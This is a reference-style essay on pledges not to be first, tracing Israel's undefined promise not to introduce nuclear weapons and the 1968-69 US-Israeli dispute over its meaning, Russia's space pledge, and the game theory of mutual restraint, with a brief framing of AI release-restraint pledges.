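# Pledges not to be first: Israel's nuclear promise, Russia's space promise, and AI release restraint

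## What a pledge not to be first promises

A pledge not to be first, or not-first pledge, is a promise to refrain from some act unless another party has already done it. The best-known examples come from arms control, where a government may be willing to go without a weapon only as long as its rivals do. Israel has promised since the 1960s that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Russia has promised since 2004 that it will not be the first to place weapons in outer space. Both promises depend on words that the two governments did not define.

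The best-known public wording of Israel's promise is in Prime Minister Levi Eshkol's *Statement to the Knesset by Prime Minister Eshkol* (1966). On 18 May of that year, he told parliament that Israel had no atomic arms and "will not be the first to introduce them into our region". Fourteen months earlier, his government had made the same promise to the United States in a secret memorandum, using the phrase "the Arab-Israel area" for the region. Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Promises Arms Sale To Israel That Balances Sale to Jordan* (1965) reproduces the text. The promise is usually called non-introduction.

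On 5 October 2004, Russia told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it would not be the first to place weapons of any kind in outer space, and it called on other states to do the same, according to the Russian government's *Concept Paper on International Initiative "No First Placement"*. The wording has hardly changed since. In May 2019, Russia and Pakistan jointly promised that neither would be first to place "weapons of any kind" in outer space, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement By The Russian Federation and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2019). The promise is known as no first placement, and a footnote to the UN General Assembly's *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2025) lists 37 states that have made it.

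Some AI developers make promises of the same form. They promise to hold back a model, or to keep a safeguard on it, unless a rival has already released a comparable model. The simplest example would be a pledge not to release a model more capable than any that rivals have released. A model is a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot. A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it, whether through a website, a paid connection for other companies' software or a download of the model's files. Internal use is the company's own use of a trained model that it has not released.

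### The general form and its blanks

Written out in full, a not-first pledge looks like this:

> Party P will not do act A, with object O, in domain D, unless one of the counted parties C has already done A.

A complete pledge would also specify who judges whether a counted party has done A, and how P can withdraw. P breaks the pledge by doing A, the "triggering act", before any counted party does. If a counted party does A first, the pledge "lapses", meaning that it no longer restrains P.

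Setting the two historical pledges against the form shows how much of it their makers filled in.

| Blank | Israel, 1966 | Russia and Pakistan, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "introduce" | "place" |
| Object | "atomic arms" | "weapons of any kind" |
| Domain | "our region" | "Outer Space" |
| Counted parties | not named | not named |
| Judge | not named | not named |
| Exit | no clause | no clause |

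The pledge's omissions matter as much as its vague words. Taken literally, "first" counts everybody, so an American or Soviet warhead in the region would have freed Israel from its promise just as an Egyptian one would. Perhaps nobody in 1966 meant that, but the wording allows it. With no judge, the pledger decides for itself whether someone else has gone first. With no exit clause, a government that wants to be rid of the pledge has a reason to claim that it has lapsed, whereas an exit clause would let the government withdraw openly.

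When the pledge lapses, the pledger is free to act but not obliged to, and what happens next depends on how ready it already is. In December 1965 the Israeli minister Yigal Allon said that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons, "but it will not be the second either", according to a weak source, a reposted reference entry (Slovaronline's *Atomic Research and Development*). A pledger that intends to move that quickly has to do most of the work beforehand, while the pledge still holds.

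Eshkol's sentence also combined a statement that Israel had no atomic arms with a promise that it would not be the first to introduce them. If acquiring a weapon does not count as introducing it, Israel could acquire one without breaking the promise, even though the statement would no longer be true.

### Promises that look similar

A no-first-use pledge is worded similarly but has a very different effect, because a state can own a large arsenal and still keep it. On 16 October 1964, the Chinese government's *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) announced China's first nuclear test and declared that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The test was consistent with the pledge because use comes after research, building, testing and deployment. In Arms Control Wonk's *An Introduction to Non-introduction* (2009), the arms control analyst Michael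 Krepon distinguished Israel's posture from those of China and India on this basis, since Israel had promised restraint in introducing nuclear weapons, while the other two had promised restraint in using them. A promise about an earlier step is stronger but usually harder for outsiders to check, whereas the explosion of a warhead above a city would be obvious.

An unconditional moratorium still applies after a rival's test, until the government that made it openly withdraws it and gives its reasons. Several governments have declared such moratoriums on testing direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth straight at a satellite. Secure World Foundation's *Non-Legally Binding Political Commitments On Space Arms Control Norms* (2023) considers whether these declarations could become customary law. Shimon Peres, then Israel's deputy defence minister, made both an unconditional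 promise and a promise not to be first when President Kennedy pressed him in 1963. According to American notes quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he said that Israel "will not introduce nuclear weapons to the region" and then that "certainly we will not be the first", a weaker promise that the first made redundant. The memorandum of 1965 kept only the weaker promise.

A treaty ban is legally binding, whereas a pledge not to be first is a political commitment. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons in orbit, whatever anyone else has put there. US national security advisor Jake Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Russia's Veto*, called this a fundamental obligation after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed it. The ban also covers other weapons of mass destruction. Russia offers its pledge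 of no first placement as a way to cover the conventional arms and new technologies that the treaty leaves out.

A not-first promise can be conditional and still be legally binding, because a treaty can contain one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) sets out draft elements for such a treaty among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and which Israel has not signed. Each party would undertake not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against another party. A state could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests in jeopardy. This exit clause is generous because the state itself decides whether the condition is met, but its departure would at least be visible.

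### Why two kept pledges leave both sides at zero

Suppose A and B have each pledged not to act first, and neither has acted yet. A may act only if B already has, and B only if A already has, so nothing happens as long as both keep their word. The Russian *Concept Paper* uses this reasoning to answer critics who object that a pledge of no first placement lets a state prepare to be second. It argues that if every capable state makes the pledge in good faith, "there will be no second, third and so on".

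The reply is logically sound, but it holds only if every capable state has made the pledge, and the 37 states on the General Assembly's list include neither the United States nor China. It also requires that no state has already done what the pledge rules out, and that every state knows this.

The last condition is where such pledges are most fragile, and a story from Rousseau helps to show why. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states and their weapons. Each side ranks the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

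| | B holds back | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 2 |
| **A acts** | A: 2, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

Both sides like the top left cell best, and they stay there if both keep their pledges. Suppose A wrongly believes that B has acted. A then thinks it is in the right-hand column, where holding back is its worst outcome and acting is one better. Believing that its pledge has lapsed, A acts. B sees this, correctly concludes that its own pledge has lapsed, and acts too. Both end up in the bottom right cell, their third choice, although neither wanted to leave the top left cell or meant to break its word. A deliberate lie works the same way. If A wants to act anyway, it can announce that B has acted, and if the pledge names no judge, nobody has the authority to overrule A.

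The belief need not even be firm. Let *g* be what A gains from joint restraint over acting alone (the distance between its first and second choices), and *h* the harm of holding back while B acts, compared with both acting (the distance between its third and fourth). If A puts the probability that B has acted at *p*, holding back is the better bet only while

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *h*).

If being left behind is nine times as bad as joint restraint is good, acting looks safer to A once it thinks the chance that B has broken the pledge is above 10 percent. At 15 percent, acting would already look safer, even though A could not honestly say the pledge had lapsed, because by its own estimate B has very probably kept it.

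Jervis held that the fear of being exploited, *h* in this notation, does most to drive states into competition. A state able to withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. His example was the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. Because a pledge not to be first is in effect an offer to come second, only the opponents could have made one sincerely.

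Restraint is harder to sustain in some rivalries than in the stag hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Jervis also discusses, each side prefers acting alone to joint restraint, so the pledger has a motive to cheat even when it is sure that the other side is holding back. Repeated dealings can weaken that motive if each side expects to lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by defecting once. But they don't solve another problem Jervis raises. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that trusts the present government's pledge may still arm against the next government.

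### Why a pledger may leave the words undefined

Precise wording seems the obvious way to prevent harmful mistakes about who has moved, but a pledger may find vagueness useful.

A pledge not to be first can keep an option open. The National Security Archive recounts that Eshkol was determined to preserve a nuclear weapons option for Israel, and that he oversaw the completion of a secret plant to reprocess spent fuel from the reactor at Dimona. He could do this and still promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons because the promise didn't define the word. Signing the NPT would have meant renouncing the option. American officials could see that the promise fell short of that. Secretary of State Dean Rusk observed that Israel's undertaking might not prevent a situation "somewhat akin to eight months of pregnancy", according to the record reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's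 *Israel Warned of Disastrous Impact of Going Nuclear*.

Vagueness also lets the other side accept a promise without endorsing what the pledger means by it. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, which Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* explains as choosing wording so ambiguous that both parties can agree to it and keep their contradictory positions. When American and Israeli negotiators could not agree in 1968 on what "introduce" meant, they exchanged separate letters instead of a joint memorandum so that neither had to adopt the other's definitions, according to National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*. Cohen and Perkovich (2009) judge in *The Obama-Netanyahu Meeting* that the formula was convenient to both governments. It also made awkward questions easier to answer. When asked about a newspaper's estimate of Israel's nuclear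 capability, the State Department spokesman Carl Bartch recalled the pledge and added, "We take that pledge at face value," according to JTA's *Israel's Pledge Not to Introduce Nuclear Bombs in Mideast*.

A definition also determines what inspectors must look for. If introducing a weapon means possessing one, they have to examine laboratories and storerooms, but if it means testing one in public, no such inspection is needed. In 1968 Israel would accept no check beyond its own word. Russia defends the same position for its space pledge on principle. Its *Concept Paper* calls a definition unnecessary for a political commitment, and verification desirable but optional. It points out that the Outer Space Treaty never defined weapons of mass destruction, and that four nuclear powers observe a moratorium on making fissile material (the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons) without verification.

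The moratorium is a poor parallel. A state that has stopped production unconditionally knows its duty without knowing what the others are doing, but a state under a not-first pledge needs that information because another party's act changes what it may do. Russia has also been less willing to accept other governments' promises without verification. When the commitment against anti-satellite missile tests came up in 2022, Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022) objected that it defined neither the weapons nor the tests and had no verification mechanism.

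## Settling which act breaks the pledge: Israel's talks with the United States, 1963 to 1970

Shimon Peres improvised Israel's promise on 2 April 1963, when President Kennedy pressed him about the country's nuclear plans. Israeli officials kept his verb, "introduce", in the memorandum of 1965 and in Eshkol's statement of 1966, but they never wrote down which act it covered. Several acts could count as introducing nuclear weapons. A country that builds a bomb has to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium, make the parts and assemble them, and it may then test the bomb, hand it to the armed forces and announce it.

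American officials noticed the gap early. In February 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained to Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, that a policy apparently meant to create ambiguity in the Arab world was also creating it in Washington, according to the record in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1966). The issue became pressing in 1968. The NPT opened for signature that July, and signing it would have replaced Israel's conditional promise with an unconditional one, subject to inspections. Israel also wanted to buy fifty F-4 Phantoms, then among the most advanced fighter-bombers in service. When Rusk pressed the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, about the treaty in September, Allon replied that Israel had no nuclear weapons and would not be the first to introduce them. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets government records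 declassified, suggests that Allon was treating introducing a weapon and possessing one as the same thing. Two months later Israel's ambassador gave the Americans a very different interpretation.

American officials were divided about how far Israel had got. At the end of 1967 State Department officials were "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had no weapons programme, because American teams had been visiting the reactor at Dimona and had found no sign of one. The historian Avner Cohen, whose research underlies the Archive's commentary, holds that some people in the CIA had known since 1966 that Israel had a full nuclear weapons capability, and that they did not tell the State Department.

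### The negotiations over the Phantoms

On 30 October 1968 Assistant Secretary of State Parker Hart invited the Israelis to draft the terms of the sale. The State Department's *297. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel* (1968) records that the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, asked whether he should follow the earlier agreement for A-4 Skyhawk aircraft. His draft followed that agreement and included a promise not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

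The Pentagon wanted more than that. The day before Hart's meeting, Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, explored for his chief, Clark Clifford, whether the United States could attach political conditions to the jets (Warnke 1968, in *Lyndon Johnson Administration*). Within a week, Warnke was running the negotiation.

At his first session with Rabin, on 4 November, Warnke explained that the United States had so far avoided becoming Israel's main arms supplier. Selling the Phantoms would end that policy and tie American security more closely to Israel's, so he wanted assurances in return. Israel was not to test or deploy strategic missiles; not to develop, manufacture or otherwise acquire strategic missiles or nuclear weapons; and was to sign and ratify the NPT. He added that the standard sales contract let the United States cancel in "unusual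 and compelling circumstances", and that an Israeli bomb would be one. The minutes are in a declassified Pentagon file that opens with a memorandum to the president from the under secretary of state, Richardson (1969), in *Israel's Nuclear Program*.

Warnke's list left out the word "introduce". He was trying to replace Israel's promise rather than asking Rabin what it meant. The new promise would be about developing, manufacturing and acquiring, which an inspector could look for.

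The next day Warnke handed over a draft memorandum of agreement. Rabin counted its conditions aloud, adding a fourth that Warnke had not listed separately, American inspections. He asked whether Israel would get no Phantoms without them, and Warnke replied, "That would be my recommendation." Rabin thought it a pity to put all this on paper for the sake of fifty aircraft, according to the State Department's *308. Memorandum of Conversation*. The US government still withholds eight and a half lines of those minutes. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969...* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) reports that Warnke told Rabin in this session that the United States had learned facts about the Israeli programme that came as a "surprise and shock". Rabin asked what they were, but Warnke's answer remains secret.

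On 8 November Rabin returned and read out a refusal. He called Article 3 of the draft, on inspections, "completely unacceptable" and said Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel", even for fifty Phantoms. He offered to repeat the old promise instead. The State Department's *309. Memorandum of Conversation* also records an argument over the word "inspect". Rabin said Israel had taken care never to use it about Dimona, because Americans who visited the reactor were guests. Warnke at once offered to write "visit". When Rabin pointed out that the two countries already had an agreement on visits, Warnke answered that it covered only Dimona and not the sites where Israel was producing missiles, and the minutes record nervous laughter from the Israelis.

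In the same meeting, Rabin and Warnke defined another disputed term, "strategic missile", in under a minute. Rabin asked what it meant in the Arab-Israeli setting, Warnke said a missile that could reach the Arab capitals, and Rabin agreed. Unlike a missile's range, a definition of "introduce" might have revealed whether Israel had nuclear warheads, and the two sides later spent a whole session on it without agreeing.

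Warnke told Rabin that the argument over wording was "mere words", since the United States could cancel the contract anyway if Israel went ahead with its missiles and bombs. But that depended on a president being willing to cancel. After the session, Israeli representatives appealed to the White House, and within days Clifford told Warnke to drop the memorandum, as the White House had requested.

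### What the two sides meant by "introduce"

With inspections and the NPT ruled out, Warnke had only Israel's existing promise to work with. On 12 November he tried to establish what it covered. The National Security Archive compares the session to a Talmudic discussion, because the two men had to settle the meaning of "nuclear weapon" before they could discuss "introduce".

Speaking as a soldier and giving his own view, Rabin said that an army would not rely on a weapons system nobody had tested, so an untested device was not yet a weapon. Warnke objected that the United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. This objection is hard to answer, since that bomb worked. But Rabin also argued that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter, and that for this "there must be public acknowledgment", as quoted in the American study of May 1969 in the Richardson file. On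 this reasoning, a secret bomb deters nobody, so a country that has one has not introduced it into the region's politics.

Warnke held that a country introduced nuclear weapons when it physically possessed them. His view fits what Washington feared, since a hidden bomb is as destructive as an announced one and a government in danger of losing a war could deploy it at short notice.

Rabin's definition of "nuclear weapon" protected both the promise and Eshkol's and Allon's statements that Israel had no nuclear weapons. If an untested device is not a weapon, those statements would be true even if Israel had a working device.

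It isn't certain whether Rabin thought that introducing nuclear weapons required both a test and an announcement, or that either was enough. According to the study of May 1969 and a Pentagon briefing paper from the following month, he required both. Burr and Cohen describe his position as a test "or any other act of official public acknowledgement". If both were required, Israel could have tested in secret, or announced an untested bomb, without breaking its pledge. The two American papers probably deserve more weight, because they were written closer to the event and Warnke's staff helped to produce them.

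On 22 November the negotiators gave up on a joint document, and each side wrote a letter instead. Rabin repeated the promise and added the undertaking about American aircraft. Warnke accepted both in his reply of 27 November, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1968) reproduces. He also stated the American definition, under which the "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" by a Middle Eastern power would count as introduction.

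The letters narrowed the promise, and neither man seems to have argued about it. Eshkol's wording had not limited whose nuclear weapons would count. Rabin now wrote that Israel would not be "the first power in the Middle East" to introduce them, which, read naturally, counts only the states of the region. The change would have mattered if Soviet forces had brought nuclear missiles to Egypt and kept them under Soviet control, a possibility that American officials examined in 1969 and thought unlikely. Israel would still have been bound by its pledge under Rabin's wording, because no Middle Eastern power would have introduced nuclear weapons.

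Rabin saw that Warnke's letter could make it look as if Israel had accepted the American definition, and he telephoned to say so. Warnke assured him that he understood the Israeli position and changed the letter's last sentence. The new version allowed the United States to cancel if Israel acted against "your policy and agreement as set forth in your letter", so the penalty depended on Israel's own words. Yet in February 1969 Warnke told his new chief that the agreement made clear that the American definition "would apply", and Pentagon papers repeated the claim through the summer. Rabin had declined to adopt the definition Warnke stated, but officials who had not heard the call could easily take the letter for a settled contract.

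The threat of cancellation would also not last long, because the United States could cancel only aircraft it had not yet delivered. Deliveries were to start in September 1969 at four a month, so Israel would have all fifty about a year later, and Washington's leverage would shrink with each delivery.

### The review of 1969

Warnke stayed on briefly under President Nixon, and on 15 February 1969 he wrote to the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, urging him to try again. His main argument was that pressure could work only before Israel finished a bomb. If the United States withheld the Phantoms only after that, Israel would be neither able nor willing to undo the work. Israel would also need conventional arms more than ever, and Washington would probably back down.

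His colleague Ralph Earle drafted letters that Nixon and Israel's new prime minister, Golda Meir, might exchange. In Earle's version, Israel would again promise not to be first, but would also undertake not to develop, test, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons without consulting the United States. Americans would visit the relevant sites every three months. These terms covered nearly every step towards a bomb, included a way to check compliance, and gave Israel a way to reopen the question openly through consultation. The Pentagon could write a more precise promise without much difficulty, but it had no way to make Israel sign it.

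On 11 April Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret review, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). He asked for American options in three situations: the current one, one in which the Americans but not the Arabs had learned that Israel had completed a device, and one in which both had learned that Israel was ready to deploy weapons. Kissinger was already treating what the Arabs knew as a separate problem from what Israel had. Burr and Cohen see the review partly as a way for the White House to take control of the issue from Laird. Kissinger left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and they suggest this may have been because its director might have sided with the Pentagon.

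The study reached him at the end of May. The State and Defense Departments agreed that Israel was making rapid progress, that an Israeli bomb would not deter Arab guerrilla attacks, and that the Soviet Union would have to respond. They also agreed that the United States could not make Israel give up the ability to build a bomb. Nobody could force Israel to destroy its designs or erase what its scientists knew. The realistic aim was to stop Israel from completing a bomb.

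They disagreed about how. State officials wanted to begin with persuasion and hold back sanctions unless it failed. They saw a contradiction in threatening to cut off conventional arms, because an Israel short of aircraft would have more reason to build bombs. The Israelis would also know that the Americans knew this. State officials also feared using up influence they needed for an Arab-Israeli peace settlement. One State Department bureau disagreed and wanted to remind Israel of Warnke's letter at the outset.

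Defense officials thought that Israel would not stop until it believed the United States was serious. They argued that persuasion had already failed and that withholding new aircraft would not endanger Israel, which was strong enough to go without them for at least a year. They also thought Israel's generals would not want to give up a reliable supply of American weapons for nuclear-armed missiles. Defense put the chance of winning assurances without a public confrontation at "say 75%". Taken literally, the figure is only the chance of avoiding a confrontation, and the wording seems to assume that Israel would give the assurances. The study shows no calculation behind the figure, so it is best read as meaning "probably".

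The Defense officials wrote that if Israel carried on, it would have "introduced" nuclear weapons under the American definition, and the United States would then have to cancel the Phantom contract. Rabin's definition avoided this problem because it did not require the United States to respond to a secret Israeli bomb.

The Americans also had no settled view of what possession meant. Defense wanted Israel to promise not to possess even those parts of a nuclear weapon "that will explode". State officials were ready to treat Israel as complying with the NPT as long as it did not finish manufacturing an explosive device. By July, officials from both departments, Kissinger and the director of the CIA had agreed on a plan for talking to the Israelis, which included a note setting a still more lenient limit. The Americans would ask Rabin to promise that Israel would not possess nuclear explosive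 devices, but decide among themselves that they could tolerate anything short of assembling a complete one.

The same plan dealt with the Jericho missile. Defense argued that a missile likely to miss its target by half a mile made little sense with an ordinary warhead, so everyone would assume that a deployed Jericho carried a nuclear one. That assumption would cause political damage whether or not the warhead existed. If Israel refused to stop making the missile, the planners would settle for a promise not to deploy it and to keep further production secret. Even the officials who favoured pressure would therefore accept secrecy, at least for missiles.

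### Nixon declines to use the jets

Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard sent the plan to Laird on 14 July and warned that if the United States did not press Israel, it would be joining a "conspiracy" that left matters dangerous to American security in Israeli hands. Two days later Kissinger told Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson by telephone that Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms for pressure, according to the transcript described in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). Nixon approved the approach to Rabin but would not use the Phantoms as leverage.

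The reason does not appear in the records. Nixon had already shown little interest in pressing other countries on the subject. When he decided to ratify the NPT in February, he forbade officials to plan any pressure on other governments to sign it. Another clue is a draft memorandum that Kissinger prepared for him around 19 July. Kissinger still thought that the jets might help persuade Israel to define "introduction" as physical possession. But he also wrote that public knowledge of an Israeli bomb was "almost as dangerous as possession itself", and he thought that Washington's real aim might be close to keeping the bomb from becoming "an established international fact". Burr and Cohen think that this reasoning may have influenced Nixon, but they found no evidence in the file that he read the draft.

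On 29 July Richardson and Packard asked Rabin whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether it would confirm that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them, and whether it would stop the Jericho missile program. Rabin gave no answer. A month later he explained that the subject was difficult for his government so close to an election. When Richardson remarked that the meaning of a word did not seem to depend on elections, Rabin said only that there were no secrets in Israel's democratic system.

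Nixon and Meir then met alone on 26 September. Burr and Cohen have found no record in either country's archives of what the two leaders agreed. When members of Kissinger's staff and the American ambassador tried to find out what Nixon had promised, Kissinger wrote on one of their memoranda that he had never seen any minutes.

The usual account of the meeting comes from Cohen and Burr's reading of later documents. They believe that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare one or let the programme become visible, and that Nixon in return called off the pressure. Two pieces of evidence support them. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel had no intention of signing the NPT, which he could hardly have said if Nixon had insisted on a signature. The White House also stopped pressing Israel after September. Neither establishes what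 Meir promised, and the White House could have stopped without any bargain, because Nixon had given up his main means of pressure in July, two months before she arrived. The meeting may have confirmed a policy he had already chosen.

### A third definition

Rabin answered the three questions in October, first to Kissinger and then, on the 15th, to Richardson. He said Israel would take up the NPT again after its elections and would not deploy missiles for at least three years. Israel took "introduction" to mean "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". He added only that this wording conformed to the language of the NPT.

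Richardson told Rabin that the reply was "both responsive and succinct". Two days later he told Nixon that the answer on introduction was "not directly responsive to our request". The second assessment was right, because the Americans had asked whether Israel would promise not to possess nuclear weapons, and Rabin had replied with a definition that avoided the word "possess".

The reference to the NPT didn't settle the question, because the treaty can support opposite readings. Article II forbids non-nuclear states to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, which suggests that a country crosses the line by making one. But Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured *and exploded* a device before 1 January 1967, which suggests that a country must also test one. Taken strictly, the date makes the promise impossible to break, since no country could become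 a nuclear-weapon state after 1966, even by exploding a device.

The table shows how the three definitions apply to some things Israel might have done while no other Middle Eastern state had nuclear weapons. It does not account for the treaty's date.

| If Israel... | Warnke, 1968: physical possession and control | Rabin, 1968: testing and public declaration | Rabin, 1969: becoming a "nuclear weapon country" |
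|---|---|---|---|
| made the parts but did not assemble them | Americans disagreed | No breach | Unclear |
| assembled a device and kept it secret and untested | Breach | No breach | Breach if making one is enough |
| tested a device in secret | Breach | Breach only if a test alone is enough | Breach |
| announced an untested device | Breach | Breach only if an announcement alone is enough | Breach if making one is enough |

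Israel's actual position was probably in the second row. The National Security Archive states that Israel had a nuclear device by 1967. If so, Israel had broken its promise under Warnke's definition at least ten months before he wrote that definition down, and the United States had grounds to cancel all undelivered Phantoms. Under Rabin's 1968 definition, Israel had not broken its promise. His 1969 version leaves the answer open, so either government could claim to be right.

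American officials at the time were less certain about the device than Cohen and Burr are. In February 1969 Warnke wrote that Israel might complete a weapon within three to six months. The May study assumed that Israel had not yet put a nuclear capability into its forces but would do so within eighteen months. In September the State Department told Nixon that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", but noted that some officials doubted it had assembled a complete one. Warnke's definition gave the clearest answers in the table, but it was hard to apply in practice because the American government could not tell which row described Israel.

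A secret test is the hardest case for Rabin's original definition. One may have taken place in 1979, when an American satellite recorded a flash that some analysts took for a nuclear test.

### Why Kissinger accepted the reply

Kissinger analysed the answers for Nixon on 8 October and returned to them on 6 November. He saw that Rabin had avoided the question about possession but still thought the reply useful. He reasoned that if Israel privately called itself a non-nuclear-weapon state, it would in effect be accepting the NPT's main obligation without signing. The new wording would also let the administration say "for the record" that Israel had assured the United States it would remain a non-nuclear state as the treaty defined one, which would give the administration a "rationale for standing down".

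Kissinger read a good deal into the reply. Rabin's sentence to Richardson explained a verb in a promise not to be first. Unlike a promise to remain a non-nuclear state, that promise would lapse if another Middle Eastern state got nuclear weapons. Kissinger also relied on the treaty's ban on manufacture, while Israel remained free to rely on the treaty's definition, under which a country has to explode a device to count as a nuclear-weapon state. If he wanted an Israeli bomb that stayed out of sight, none of this mattered much, because the reply gave him a sentence to quote if anyone asked and did not oblige him to find out whether it was true.

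The United States soon lost its last means of finding out. An American team had visited Dimona in July 1969 and complained that Israeli restrictions prevented a full examination. Its members partly blamed Washington, which they said was not prepared to support a real inspection in which they could ask "directly pertinent questions". By then, both governments were in practice observing the distinction between visiting and inspecting that Rabin had insisted on eight months earlier. Ambassador Walworth Barbour asked Meir for another visit but did not get one.

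The White House decided to end the visits and did not tell the officials who arranged them. In June 1970 Robert Munn, who worked on Israel at the State Department, was still trying to schedule the next one. Laird later recalled that Kissinger kept the proposal from reaching the committee that could have approved it, because he feared being outvoted.

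## Judging what an undefined pledge restrained: Israel since 1970

After the American visits to Dimona ended, outsiders could judge Israel's promise only by its public actions and by leaks. In 1974 a Special National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Israel "already has produced nuclear weapons". Thirty members of Congress quoted the estimate in a letter that Rep. Joaquin Castro's office (2026) published.

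Yitzhak Rabin, who became prime minister that year, said otherwise when a reporter asked him for a yes-or-no answer on whether Israel had a nuclear bomb. "Israel is not a nuclear state," he replied, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, at a press conference with the Mexican president, Luis Echeverría. Some years later, in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said that this was what the promise not to be first meant. His answer to the reporter was accurate under his own 1968 definition, which left out untested and unannounced devices, but false under Warnke's, which depended on physical possession.

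### What Israel built and what it left undone

Israel has almost certainly built an arsenal. Kristensen and Korda's *Israeli nuclear forces* estimates that it had about 90 warheads in January 2024 and notes that some analysts estimate as many as 300. Their publisher, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), still estimated about 90 in 2026, according to Al Jazeera's *Nuclear risks rise as powers expand and modernise arsenals*. Kristensen and Norris (2014) had estimated 80 and considered many of the higher public claims exaggerated.

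The agreement on 90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the best-known estimates share an author. Hans Kristensen co-wrote both the 2014 estimate and SIPRI's, and he directed the nuclear information project at the Federation of American Scientists, which analysts also cite for the figure.

Nobody outside Israel can count its warheads, so analysts estimate the number from the plutonium Israel could have made and the aircraft and missiles that could carry the bombs, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2022). A 1980 study for Congress estimated that the Dimona reactor could produce 9 to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year from 1965. Sixty years at that rate would yield 540 to 600 kilograms, enough for 108 to 120 warheads at an assumed five kilograms each. The result depends heavily on assumptions about the reactor's power, its shutdowns and the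 bomb design. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Israel's Nuclear Inventory* estimates that Israel has enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, more than the 90 it is thought to have built.

Israel also has aircraft and Jericho missiles that could deliver the warheads. Kristensen and Korda assume that Israel stores the warheads away from the launchers in peacetime. Some experts think its submarines could fire nuclear cruise missiles, but the Center finds no solid evidence that they carry any.

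The table compares this record with the two definitions from 1968. It leaves out Rabin's formula of 1969, which can support either reading.

| Step | Israel's record since 1970 | Breach if possession counts (Warnke) | Breach if only testing and public acknowledgement count (Rabin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building warheads | About 90, by the usual estimate | Yes | No |
| Deploying them | Launchers in service, warheads probably stored apart | Yes | No |
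| Testing | No confirmed test, one suspected in 1979 | Yes, because a test requires possession | Only if a test alone is enough |
| Declaring | No official declaration, several near-admissions | Yes, if the declaration is true | Only if a declaration alone is enough |

On Rabin's reading, the pledge could have restrained Israel only from testing nuclear weapons and declaring that it had them. It did not limit the size of the arsenal.

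In October 1969 Israel made a separate promise not to deploy missiles for at least three years, which was easier to judge. Israel probably deployed its first nuclear-capable ballistic missile around 1973, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Israel Nuclear Overview*, to which Avner Cohen contributed. If that date is right, Israel waited the full three years, though perhaps not much longer.

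### The hard cases, from 1973 to 2023

When Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan reportedly proposed demonstrating Israel's nuclear capability and took some steps to put the nuclear forces on alert. Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected the demonstration. Exploding a bomb for the enemy to see would have been a test and an acknowledgement, so it would have broken the pledge under any of the definitions.

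That does not show that the pledge stopped her. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Meir declined because she did not believe Israel's survival was at stake. Shimon Peres had suggested a similar demonstration before the 1967 war, and Levi Eshkol's government had declined that too. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear display during a crisis, whatever Israel had promised.

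The flash of 1979 is harder to judge because nobody has established what it was. On 22 September an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean off southern Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. In October a US National Security Council report stated that the intelligence community had "high confidence" that there had been a low-yield nuclear explosion. But a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina reviewed the data and gave Israel the benefit of the doubt, as Michael Krepon recounts on Arms Control Wonk. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman disputed that conclusion in *The Nuclear Express*. Krepon found errors and unsupported claims in the book but thought its account of the flash too serious to dismiss.

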